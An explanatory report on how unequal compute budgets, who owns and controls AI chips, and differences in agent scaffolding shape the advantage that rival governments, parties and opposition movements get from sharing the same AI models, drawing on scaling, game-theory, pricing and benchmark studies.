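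The function log log C grows extremely slowly. In base ten, it is 1 when C is 10¹⁰ and reaches 2 only when C is 10¹⁰⁰. It marks the boundary because, after t years, the logarithms of the two budgets are roughly t log a and t log b, and their ratio settles at log b / log a. Taking a second logarithm turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, so the gap neither closes nor widens. If performance grows with log C instead, as an Elo rating with a fixed slope does, the gap widens every year.

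This example uses invented numbers to show how far two measures of the same rivalry can diverge. The richer side's compute grows tenfold a year and the poorer side's about 3.2-fold. Each side's failure rate on a fixed test is C^(−0.2), where C is its compute, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 100 Elo points in direct contests.

| Year | Richer side's failures | Poorer side's failures | Gap in points | Richer side's score against the poorer |
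|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 63% | 23 | 64% |
| 5 | 10% | 32% | 22 | 81% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 9 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 1% | 1 | 99.7% |

By year 20 the poorer side scores almost as well as the richer side on the test, but it still loses almost every contest. If the task is to draft a legally sound bill, the test column is the relevant one, and the poorer side is at little disadvantage. The last column matters when the two sides' plans work directly against each other.

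Fogelson and colleagues similarly point out that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra compute doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which covers more than 110,000 games between programs, estimates that Stockfish needs to examine fewer than 1,000 positions per move to beat a good club player. Compute still matters against another program with a bigger budget.

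Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover winner-take-all contests. It treats performance as a function of one actor's compute, whereas winning a government contract or a parliamentary majority depends on who comes first. A richer rival could win the whole prize every time even as its lead shrinks toward zero. Where chance affects the ranking, Fogelson and colleagues suggest using win rates or Elo instead, which again raises the question of whether the slope flattens.

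Fogelson and colleagues are more optimistic about inference than about competition in general. Most studies of inference scaling use benchmark accuracy, which can't exceed 100 per cent, so a poorer user must catch up eventually. Fogelson and colleagues also note that Jones's ratings levelled off with more search, although the definition of Elo doesn't require that. But they point out that accuracy can be restated as reliability, and a gap measured that way can persist. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point to a score but removes nine-tenths of the failures. They leave open what happens when one actor uses its extra inference to do more tasks instead of thinking harder about each.

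These results all concern the long run. In the invented example, the test gap is still near its peak in year 5, when a full parliamentary term ends in many countries. If the opposition loses that election, later convergence does not change the result.

### Players with limited computing power

Game theorists studied rivals with unequal computing power long before language models existed. They often model each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. A machine with more states can play a more complicated strategy.

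In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993), Elchanan Ben-Porath found that when a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss is repeated without end, a player with a larger automaton gets no lasting advantage unless it is exponentially larger. In a guessing game, for example, one player picks heads or tails each round and the other tries to match. The player with the smaller automaton can toss a coin 20 times in advance, write down the results and play them in a loop, which takes 20 states. There are about a million such lists, so an automaton that had to remember any list it might observe would need about a million states.

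The result depends on the weaker player choosing its list secretly and at random. It also depends on counting states, which makes the weaker player seem safer than it would be in practice. A real computer can store 20 coin tosses in 20 bits, so any laptop would spot the loop soon after it repeated. A party that tossed a fresh coin every round would be safe from a rival of any size, but few political decisions are symmetrical enough for a coin toss to be good strategy.

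Computing limits can also help rivals cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. When everyone knows the game will last exactly 100 rounds, perfectly rational players betray each other from the start. Betrayal is certain in round 100 because there is no future cooperation to protect, which makes it certain in round 99 too, and so on back to round 1. An automaton with too few states to count to 100 can't time a last-minute betrayal. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that nearly full cooperation can be stable even between machines big enough to count the rounds, provided their size has some upper bound. The theorem doesn't show that players will reach this outcome, but it does mean that more compute might destabilise a truce between coalition partners rather than help either of them.

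In *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2010), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass model players who can run any program but whose payoffs fall with the computation it uses, so a sensible player may stop short of the best answer. If a player wins a prize for correctly saying whether a very long number is prime, is fined for a wrong answer and gets a small sum for passing, it can be rational to pass. Deducting for computation can also leave a game with no stable outcome. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual solution is for both players to choose at random. If choosing at random lowers the payoff more than always playing rock does, each player does better by playing rock when the other is random, but a player who always plays rock loses to paper.

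Under these assumptions, a rival's advantage depends on the cost of compute relative to the value of the prize. Winning a national election is worth so much to a governing party that the token bill would hardly affect how long the party ran a model. The same bill might give a small party in a council by-election good reason to stop early.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

The best experiment for rivals with a shared model would have two copies of one language model play poker, negotiate in the board game Diplomacy or haggle over a price, with a much larger token budget for one copy. Such experiments are easy to design but seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is relevant because its agents bargained with each other for real goods, but it compared different models, not different budgets.

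Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then listed goods, made offers and closed deals in an office chat channel without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest. In the real market, which was one of the all-Opus versions, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

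Participants with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku (2.07, p = 0.001). For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about an eighth of the $20 average price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates include only completed deals, so they may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. Items that Opus offered were about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

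Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold, what they sold for after Anthropic adjusted for higher asking prices, or what buyers paid. This suggests that telling a weak agent to be tough is no substitute for using a better one. It is only weak evidence that prompting doesn't matter, because the participants chose their own instructions and the sample was small. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra that did find an effect of people's prompts.

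In a complicated negotiation, a bigger compute budget for the same model might have an effect like switching from Haiku to Opus, because an agent could work through many possible packages before making an offer. It probably wouldn't add much to haggling over ping-pong balls, where there is little to calculate and the price depends mainly on what each side knows about the other's limit.

The participants with Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their agents' deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, and participants with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. A party whose agent loses a little in every negotiation over committee seats or budget lines may likewise see nothing wrong with the results,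 and so have no reason to pay for more compute.

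## Who controls the compute: states, militaries, parties and opposition movements

A party that wants more compute for its AI adviser can buy chips, rent somebody else's, or pay a company that runs the model and charges by the token. The choice affects the price and determines who can cut off the compute and who can see what the party asks. An adviser that stops working a week before polling day is of little use, and a party would be better off with no adviser than with one whose conversations its opponents can read.

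### Chips, rentals and tokens

A party can run a model on its own chips only if it has the weights, which usually means that the model is open-weight, so anyone can download it. A large open-weight model might have a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs a server with about eight H100s.

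AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, eight would cost $240,000. Each draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a data centre's total power draw at roughly twice that of its chips, so electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour would add about $1,200 a month. If a cloud company charged $3 an hour per chip, renting all eight continuously would cost about $17,500 a month, and buying would become cheaper after about 15 months. These round numbers leave out staff, but they suggest that a party should rent for a six-week campaign, while a defence ministry that expects to use the chips for years should probably buy.

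Most users buy tokens from a provider instead of running the model themselves, because this is cheaper for anyone with only a few questions. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, and one read can serve dozens of users. A provider with millions of customers can keep its chips busy, while a party that asks one question at a time leaves most of its own server's capacity idle.

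| Arrangement | Who can interrupt it | Who can see the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | Whoever controls the building and the electricity | The owner's staff, and anyone who breaks in |
| Rented chips | The cloud company and the governments it answers to | Possibly the cloud company, which in any case knows how much the customer uses and when |
| Tokens | The provider, its cloud suppliers and their governments | The provider, which handles every question and answer |

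A customer who pays for tokens often depends, without noticing, on both the company that developed the model and the company that owns the compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

Providers may promise to delete conversations quickly, but a valid legal order overrides that promise. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if the server is in Frankfurt. A foreign trade ministry that asks an American model how to handle a tariff dispute with Washington is therefore relying on the American government not to demand its conversations.

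### What a month of advice costs

The newsletter TheWhiteBox lists token prices for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, the family before GPT-6. A million tokens cost $5 to read and $30 to write on Sol, $2.50 and $15 on Terra, and $1 and $6 on Luna. If an adviser reads four tokens for each one it writes, the average price per million is $10 on Sol, $5 on Terra and $2 on Luna.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The table compares that rate, over a month of 22 working days, with smaller budgets. The last column shows how many runs of 10 million tokens each budget buys. McFadyen and colleagues allowed this extended token budget on very hard mathematics problems, and one such run costs $100 on Sol.

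| Monthly budget | Equivalent to | Tokens on Sol | 10-million-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | The price of a basic subscription | 2 million | A fifth of one |
| $1,000 | A small party's software budget | 100 million | 10 |
| $52,800 | One adviser at $2,400 a day | 5.3 billion | 528 |
| $528,000 | Ten such advisers | 53 billion | 5,280 |

The small party could get 50 runs for its $1,000 by switching to Luna, but then it would no longer be using the same model as its rival.

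OpenAI's researchers mostly run coding agents, and their employer doesn't pay list prices. Their figures show what people use when nobody asks them to economise, which may be far more than a political adviser needs. Consumption has also risen very fast since August, when the median was just over $600 a day and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes a pace that would turn $600 into $2,400 in two months. The highest figure, $23,000 a day, comes from Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026). One person at that rate for a month would cost about as much as the ten advisers in the table.

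Ten advisers would cost $6.3 million a year. A national government could easily afford that, and a major party in a rich country could if it cut other spending. At the 2024 general election, British law let a party that contested every seat in Great Britain spend about £34 million on its national campaign. A party with $1,000 a month for compute has one fifty-third of the budget of a party with a single heavy user. Under the Elo slopes in the previous section, the richer party would have a 55 per cent chance of winning if each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, and a 73 per cent chance if it adds 100.

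Money doesn't guarantee access to enough tokens, because providers limit how many a customer may use per minute and commonly raise the limit only as the customer builds up a payment record. An adviser needs 500,000 tokens a minute to use 5.3 billion in 22 eight-hour days. A party that opens an account three weeks before an election may be unable to spend what it has raised.

Speed costs extra too. OpenAI has sold a batch service at half price to customers who can wait up to a day, and a faster priority service at a premium. A party drafting a manifesto over the summer can use the batch service. Every party will want the priority service on the night a coalition collapses, and the small party's budget will then buy even less than the table shows.

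Buyers also can't easily tell whether they needed all the tokens they paid for, since providers charge for hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows why a provider might use too many. In its example, a provider can answer with 70 per cent accuracy at a cost of 25 cents or with 90 per cent accuracy at a cost of $1, and it adds a 25 per cent margin to either. The expensive mode earns it four times the profit. If the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, the extra 20 points are worth 40 cents but cost 75 cents to produce. The provider still chooses the expensive mode, because its only competitor offers even worse value. In experiments with open-weight models, the market lost up to 19 per cent of the value it could have produced.

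The spending in that example is no longer wasteful once a percentage point is worth more than 3.75 cents to the user. In deciding whether to call an election, a percentage point is worth far more than that. The bill would be worth checking for routine work, such as summarising the morning's newspapers 300 times a year.

### Whether the bill is rising

The poorer party's prospects depend partly on how these prices change, and researchers disagree about that. In the December 2025 post *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord argues that the best performance is getting more expensive. Ord uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Ord divides the spending a model needs to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon,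 which gives an hourly rate comparable to a wage.

At their cheapest, the models on METR's chart cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs rise steeply as each model approaches its limit. Grok 4 goes from 40 cents to $13, and o3 reaches $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially, and compares the leading results to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not what is practical. The chart covers few models, and Ord warns that the true costs of some OpenAI models could be several times lower because METR estimated their prices from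 an older, more expensive model.

Epoch AI replied that every model in the comparison was among the best available when it came out, so the comparison can't show how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. Developers cut costs by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason in fewer words, and running them on better chips. If costs fall tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it will cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI concedes that the trend may slow, because very small models may never make good agents and heavily compressed ones tend to be brittle.

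Ord's division of the spending cap by the horizon also overstates the cost of a typical task. To reach its longest horizon, a model needs a cap high enough to cover its most expensive successes, some of them on tasks much longer than the horizon. In METR's records of individual runs, the median cost of GPT-5's successes on one- to two-hour tasks was $1.29 at market token prices. Across successive models, successful work at the horizon has cost roughly 3 per cent of what a person would charge, with no upward trend. These figures cover only successes, which probably tend to be the easier tasks of any given length, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

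So Ord's figures are probably a poor guide to the average bill, but a better one to the cost of a model's highest performance, where further improvement requires paying much more. Rivals who both have the basic capabilities will be competing at that level.

The rate at which costs fall also determines how long a poorer rival has to wait for today's best advice. If one side has R times the other's budget and costs fall by a factor of d each year, the wait is log R / log d years. The party with $1,000 a month would wait 1.7 years for what the party with $52,800 a month can buy today if costs fall tenfold a year, and 2.5 years if they fall fivefold, which is about half of a four-year term.

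Prices could fall more slowly than costs if demand grows faster than supply. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, while use by OpenAI's median researcher grew fourfold in about two months. Use can't keep doubling every month for long, but while it does, small customers are likely to face tight rate limits.

### Who has the chips

Private companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Much of this compute is for rent, so its owners aren't always its users. The public sector's share has shrunk. In the clusters that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers, companies' share of computing power rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. That dataset includes only 10 to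 20 per cent of global capacity, so the direction is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Of the AI compute added since 2022, 72 per cent is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. American companies also operate data centres abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. If investment is proportional to compute, about 85 per cent of the world's AI compute is either in the United States or under an American operator. This estimate is crude because it combines two datasets that measure different things.

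ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a University of Oxford study that found AI data centres in only 33 countries, with a handful each in South America and Africa. The World Bank put low-income countries' share of co-location capacity (data-centre space rented out for other firms' servers) at less than 0.1 per cent in June 2025. Two rival parties in such a country may have equal access to a model that runs entirely abroad, but neither can do anything if it stops.

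CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks 185 government-backed projects, 59 per cent of them for infrastructure such as data centres. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

National supercomputers are much smaller than the largest company ones. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 23,536 advanced Nvidia chips in JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, and 10,752 in Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, against 200,000 in Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. But JUPITER has the chips to run nearly 3,000 copies of a trillion-weight model at once, which should be enough for any government that wants advice. The government would have more difficulty getting time on a machine that scientists have already booked, and having a model worth running.

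Leicht argued in the early days of reasoning models that a country can't be an independent importer of AI without the compute to run it, because nobody can stockpile intelligence like oil. The argument holds for tokens, which stop as soon as the provider closes the account, but it holds less well for chips. Chips already in the country keep working for years after a supplier imposes an embargo, although rivals pull ahead with newer ones.

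American export controls on China are the largest test of such an embargo, and some chips have got past them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. American rules also generally let Chinese customers rent chips abroad, subject to sanctions and limits on how they use them, according to Epoch AI. The controls still seem to have had a large effect. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

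Allies of the United States can buy almost anything but control little of it. University of Oxford researchers told the British Parliament in 2026 that Britain hosts much AI infrastructure but doesn't control enough of it to depend on in a crisis. A day later, a Commons committee warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for technology.

### Militaries and their suppliers

Armies and intelligence agencies want to use the companies' technology without the companies seeing what they do with it. The usual compromise is a classified cloud, a set of data centres that a commercial firm builds to military security standards and cuts off from the public internet. Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ and its domestic security service MI5 reportedly store secret material on Amazon's platform, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

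A firm that can't read a military customer's files can still withdraw service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had looked at its own business records and not at the customer's content, so billing and usage records were apparently enough for it to act.

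The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon went further, because the government retaliated. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence work.

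Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

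A company that trains a model decides what the model will refuse to do, and can change this in the next version. The Pentagon can punish one provider and buy from another because several American companies sell models of similar quality. A smaller state that relied on a single foreign provider would have to accept the provider's terms or do without, and an opposition party has no way to punish a provider.

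### Ruling parties and their opponents

A ruling party rarely needs to buy much compute for itself, because ministries have their own subscriptions, analysts and sometimes a national cluster. In countries with a neutral civil service, officials may not use these for campaigning, but ordinary government work can still help the party. If the finance ministry runs ten thousand simulations of a tax cut, the prime minister also learns whether the party can afford to promise the cut before the election. The opposition has to pay for its own simulations and has worse data to run them on. Where the civil service answers to the party, nothing stops the party from using the state's compute for its campaign.

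Governments can also interrupt their opponents' access to compute. Uganda's communications regulator ordered internet providers to suspend service on the eve of the January 2021 presidential election, and the blackout lasted about five days. A party that relied on a foreign chatbot would have lost access to it during the vote and the count, while a government running a model on its own on-site server could have kept using it.

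Providers' restrictions can have a similar effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have long left China, Russia and Iran off their lists of supported countries, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies under majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. Such bans are aimed at governments and the firms close to them, but they may well hurt dissidents more, because a government has intelligence services, front companies and perhaps its own models, while a dissident in Tehran has to rely on a borrowed phone number and a virtual private network.

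Subscriptions also create a record. An account is usually tied to a payment card and a phone number, and local banks and telephone companies will hand over both if the police ask. Leicht expected reliance on large clusters to make surveillance easier, since a government could watch everyone who uses the best models by watching a few clusters. He expected this effect to fade as costs fell and smaller machines caught up.

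A donor can pay the bill instead, but many countries treat free or discounted services as political donations and often forbid them if the donor is foreign. A donor may also stop paying when the party falls in the polls, which is when it most needs advice.

Exile solves more of these problems than one might expect, because advice can be short. An office in Vilnius or Warsaw can use five billion tokens on a question and reduce the result to a 2,000-word memo. That is about 12,000 characters, which would fit in 75 text messages, or a traveller could carry it on paper. Sending information out to the exiles is more dangerous, because they need somebody inside the country to tell them who is wavering and who is in prison.

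A party that runs an open-weight model on a computer inside the country needs no account, donor or internet connection, and no provider can switch the model off. But a good laptop has perhaps 32 or 64 gigabytes of memory, and the trillion-weight model needs 500. The party must either use a much smaller model, and so no longer share one with its rivals, or find an eight-chip server, which draws several kilowatts and which the police can seize.

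## Scaffolding: the tools, memory and search built around a model

Two parties with the same model and token budget can still get different advice if their scaffolds differ. According to *MedicalHarness* (2026), the scaffold controls what information the model receives, how its actions take effect, and when the work stops.

### One question with and without a scaffold

Suppose a prime minister wants to know how three coalition partners (a farmers' party, a liberal party and a regional party) would react to an early election. In a plain chat, the model answers from its training and whatever an aide typed in. It might predict that the farmers will object because they are low in the polls, the liberals will be pleased, and the regional party will ask for something in return. This is sensible, but the poll behind it could be eight months old, and nothing in the chat would show that.

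A full scaffold would first prompt the model to divide the task into smaller questions, such as each party's finances and its leader's past conduct, and then give each question to a separate run. Each question then gets more attention than it would in a single page. But the liberals may stay only if the farmers do, and a scaffold that handles the partners one at a time can miss this.

Each run can use tools such as a web search for current polls, a program that adds up seats, and perhaps a link to the party's own databases. These tools replace outdated facts with current ones, but they also introduce errors. For example, a run may pick up an article about a foreign party with the same name, and later steps will use it as established fact.

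Stored memory lets the adviser use earlier work. A note might record that the farmers' leader threatened to quit over the last two budgets and stayed both times, which the chat would not have in its context unless somebody mentioned it. A wrong note does more damage than a wrong answer, because the scaffold will retrieve the note for every later question about the farmers.

The scaffold can then search over plans. Suppose it considers five, which differ in the election date and in who hears about it first. If each of the three partners can support the plan, abstain or leave the government, there are 27 possible combinations of reactions to each plan and 135 in all. A chat answer would probably cover two or three. But if the model predicts each partner's reaction correctly 70 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right only 34 per cent of the time. Searching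 more combinations does not improve those predictions.

A program can then check that the seats add up and that the date is legal. A second copy of the model can look for weaknesses in the plan, but it has the same blind spots as the copy that wrote it.

Finally, a coordinating run merges the results into a memo. It may detect that two runs used different polls. It may also drop a caveat, so that "the farmers will probably stay, though their treasurer's resignation is odd" reaches the prime minister as "the farmers will stay".

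### The same model in different scaffolds

Nobody seems to have run this comparison on a real coalition, but researchers have run many like it on software and office tasks, where they can score the results.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks to which anyone can submit a model in any scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected similar results from several software benchmarks. The most controlled test is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and using a tool. Another had the model write a plan and then carry it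 out. The third had the model act as planner, actor and rater.

| Test | Model | Weakest scaffold | Strongest scaffold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repairs) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 68% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GAIA, harder questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | Starace |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | Guo and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 76.4% | Guo and colleagues |
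| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 55.4% | Zhang and colleagues |

The gaps in the table are some of the larger ones. Across the 20 models with at least three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points. This median overstates what a party would gain by switching from one decent scaffold to another, because it compares the best with the worst and the submissions also differ in their settings. The 34-point gap in the first row is between a scaffold made for software repair and a general-purpose one.

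Starace's 28-point gap may also overstate the benefit of scaffolding. The simple loop used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so part of the gap may come from the tool. The figure also excludes runs spoiled by a fault on the provider's side, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. On the same questions, GPT-5.5 gained only about 6 points from the best scaffold.

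Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same standard scaffold, while changing the scaffold shifted a single model's score by 9.5 points. This is good evidence for software. If it also holds for political work, a party would often gain more from choosing its scaffold carefully than from choosing among leading models.

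Some of a scaffold's advantage comes from using more compute. With Claude Opus 4.6, a scaffold that scored 76.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench fed the model a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt, while one that scored 62.9 per cent fed it 79,000. But better scaffolds don't always use more. In Starace's test, the plan-first scaffold made about 6 tool calls per harder question, compared with 22 for the simple loop. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was still the most accurate combination and the cheapest per correct answer.

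Elaborate scaffolds aren't reliably better than simple ones. Guo and colleagues report that a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code reached 76.8 per cent on a software benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5, against 77.6 per cent for a much more elaborate one. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80 to 100 per cent.

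Scaffolds seem to matter less when the job is to apply written rules to a case. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking conduct rules in five scaffolds, and the averages ranged only from 87.3 to 92.1 per cent. The scaffold's effect was statistically significant for two of the four models. One of them complied in 93.6 per cent of cases when a reviewer checked its work and in 82.1 per cent when it had to search for the policy. A party that wants an agent to respect electoral law should probably give the model the text of the law rather than rely on it to look it up.

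A different scaffold may also change which problems an agent solves without increasing how many it solves, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found on several benchmarks. Two rivals could then each notice things the other misses, though neither gets better advice overall.

### Forecasting bots

Forecasting is the scored task most similar to political strategy. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament series called FutureEval, in which bots, each a model in a scaffold, predict events in politics, economics, technology and other fields. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions.

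Forecasting bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten best bots as a team scored −0.26 against the professionals, compared with −20.03 a year earlier. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. The bots' probability was typically 18 per cent lower than the professionals' a year earlier and is now 0.3 per cent lower, which is a statistical tie.

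Better models and better scaffolds both contribute to a bot's ranking in Metaculus's forecasting tournaments, and their effects are hard to separate. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news, run one prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the answers. The best of these came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus takes this decline as a sign that scaffolds are improving. But other bot makers could switch to newer models during the season, while the simple bots could not. Nine of the ten best-placed makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4, while the best simple bot ran on GPT-5.1, so newer models may explain much of the decline.

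Metaculus also ran eleven bots on one model, DeepSeek-R1, with different ways of searching for information. Their scores were too close to name a winner, or even to clearly separate the leading news search from no research.

Metaculus used a survey to compare 33 features of about 40 bots with their scores, and found no significant link after correcting for the number of tests. Having a model criticise its own forecasts had a correlation of −0.07 with the score, and combining several models had one of −0.10. The correlation for development time was higher, at 0.32. With so few bots, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

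*AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives a cleaner result because it tested one component by itself. The system makes ten separate forecasts, then a supervising agent finds where they disagree and searches for evidence to resolve the disagreement. Adding this agent improved the Brier score from 0.1199 to 0.1125. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. A supervisor that only read the forecasts, without searching, added less, so the critic in the coalition example should be able to look things up.

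Scaffolds can also make a forecast easier to question. The one in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) records a base rate, then each circumstance that shifts it, and combines them as odds. In an invented example, a junior partner left the government in 5 of 20 comparable early elections, so the odds start at 1 to 3. The farmers' collapse in the polls triples the odds to even, and the offer of a ministry then halves them to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. A minister who thinks the farmers don't care about ministries can remove that step and get 50 per cent.

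None of this shows that a party needs a forecasting agent, and a good polling average may be enough to predict the seat count. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the evidence mixed and notes that removing the language model from a hybrid system sometimes leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it.

### What search added to game-playing programs

Programs for Go, poker and Diplomacy used search long before language models did, and they show how much search can improve a trained model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) had an Elo rating of 3,055 when its network chose moves directly and 5,185 when the same network guided a search. That gap of 2,130 points implies odds of more than 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search.

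The poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals in 2017. It had computed a general strategy in advance, and during play it calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of each hand. Noam Brown, who built it with Tuomas Sandholm, said in a 2024 talk that giving a poker program 20 seconds to compute had improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger.

The board game Diplomacy is somewhat like coalition politics, in that seven players move at the same time and each player's success depends on what the others do. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), Gray, Lerer and colleagues trained a network on human games and used it to list a few likely moves for each player. A search then tried combinations of these moves and gave more weight to those that did well. The program ranked in the top 2 per cent of players on a Diplomacy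 website.

Later work found a limit to this. A program trained only by playing itself did badly among opponents trained on human play, because it planned as if they shared conventions that only it used. Cicero, a 2022 program that also negotiated in English, therefore kept its plans close to what a human player would probably do. A search over coalition plans has the same weakness. If the plan is based on the wrong assumption that the farmers' leader will calculate as the model does, a longer search will make it more thorough without correcting that error.

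### Why ten agents may add little to one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team of agents in 260 configurations, with the same total compute for each. A team under a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, but every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse on a planning task in a game.

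The difference comes from how easily agents can split the work. One agent can read about a company's revenue while another reads about its costs. But in a plan, each step depends on the one before, so an agent that knows only part of the plan chooses steps that don't fit the rest. In the coalition question, agents can easily split the research on the three parties, but not the planning of the order of announcements.

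Kim and colleagues also found that using a team of agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This threshold is rough, since their statistical model explains only 37 per cent of the variation in performance. Teams whose agents worked separately amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold for teams with a coordinator that checked the work.

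Because the total token budget was fixed, each agent in a team had fewer tokens than an agent working alone. A government that could afford a full budget for every agent would avoid this limit, so the test probably understates what a team could do for a rich user.

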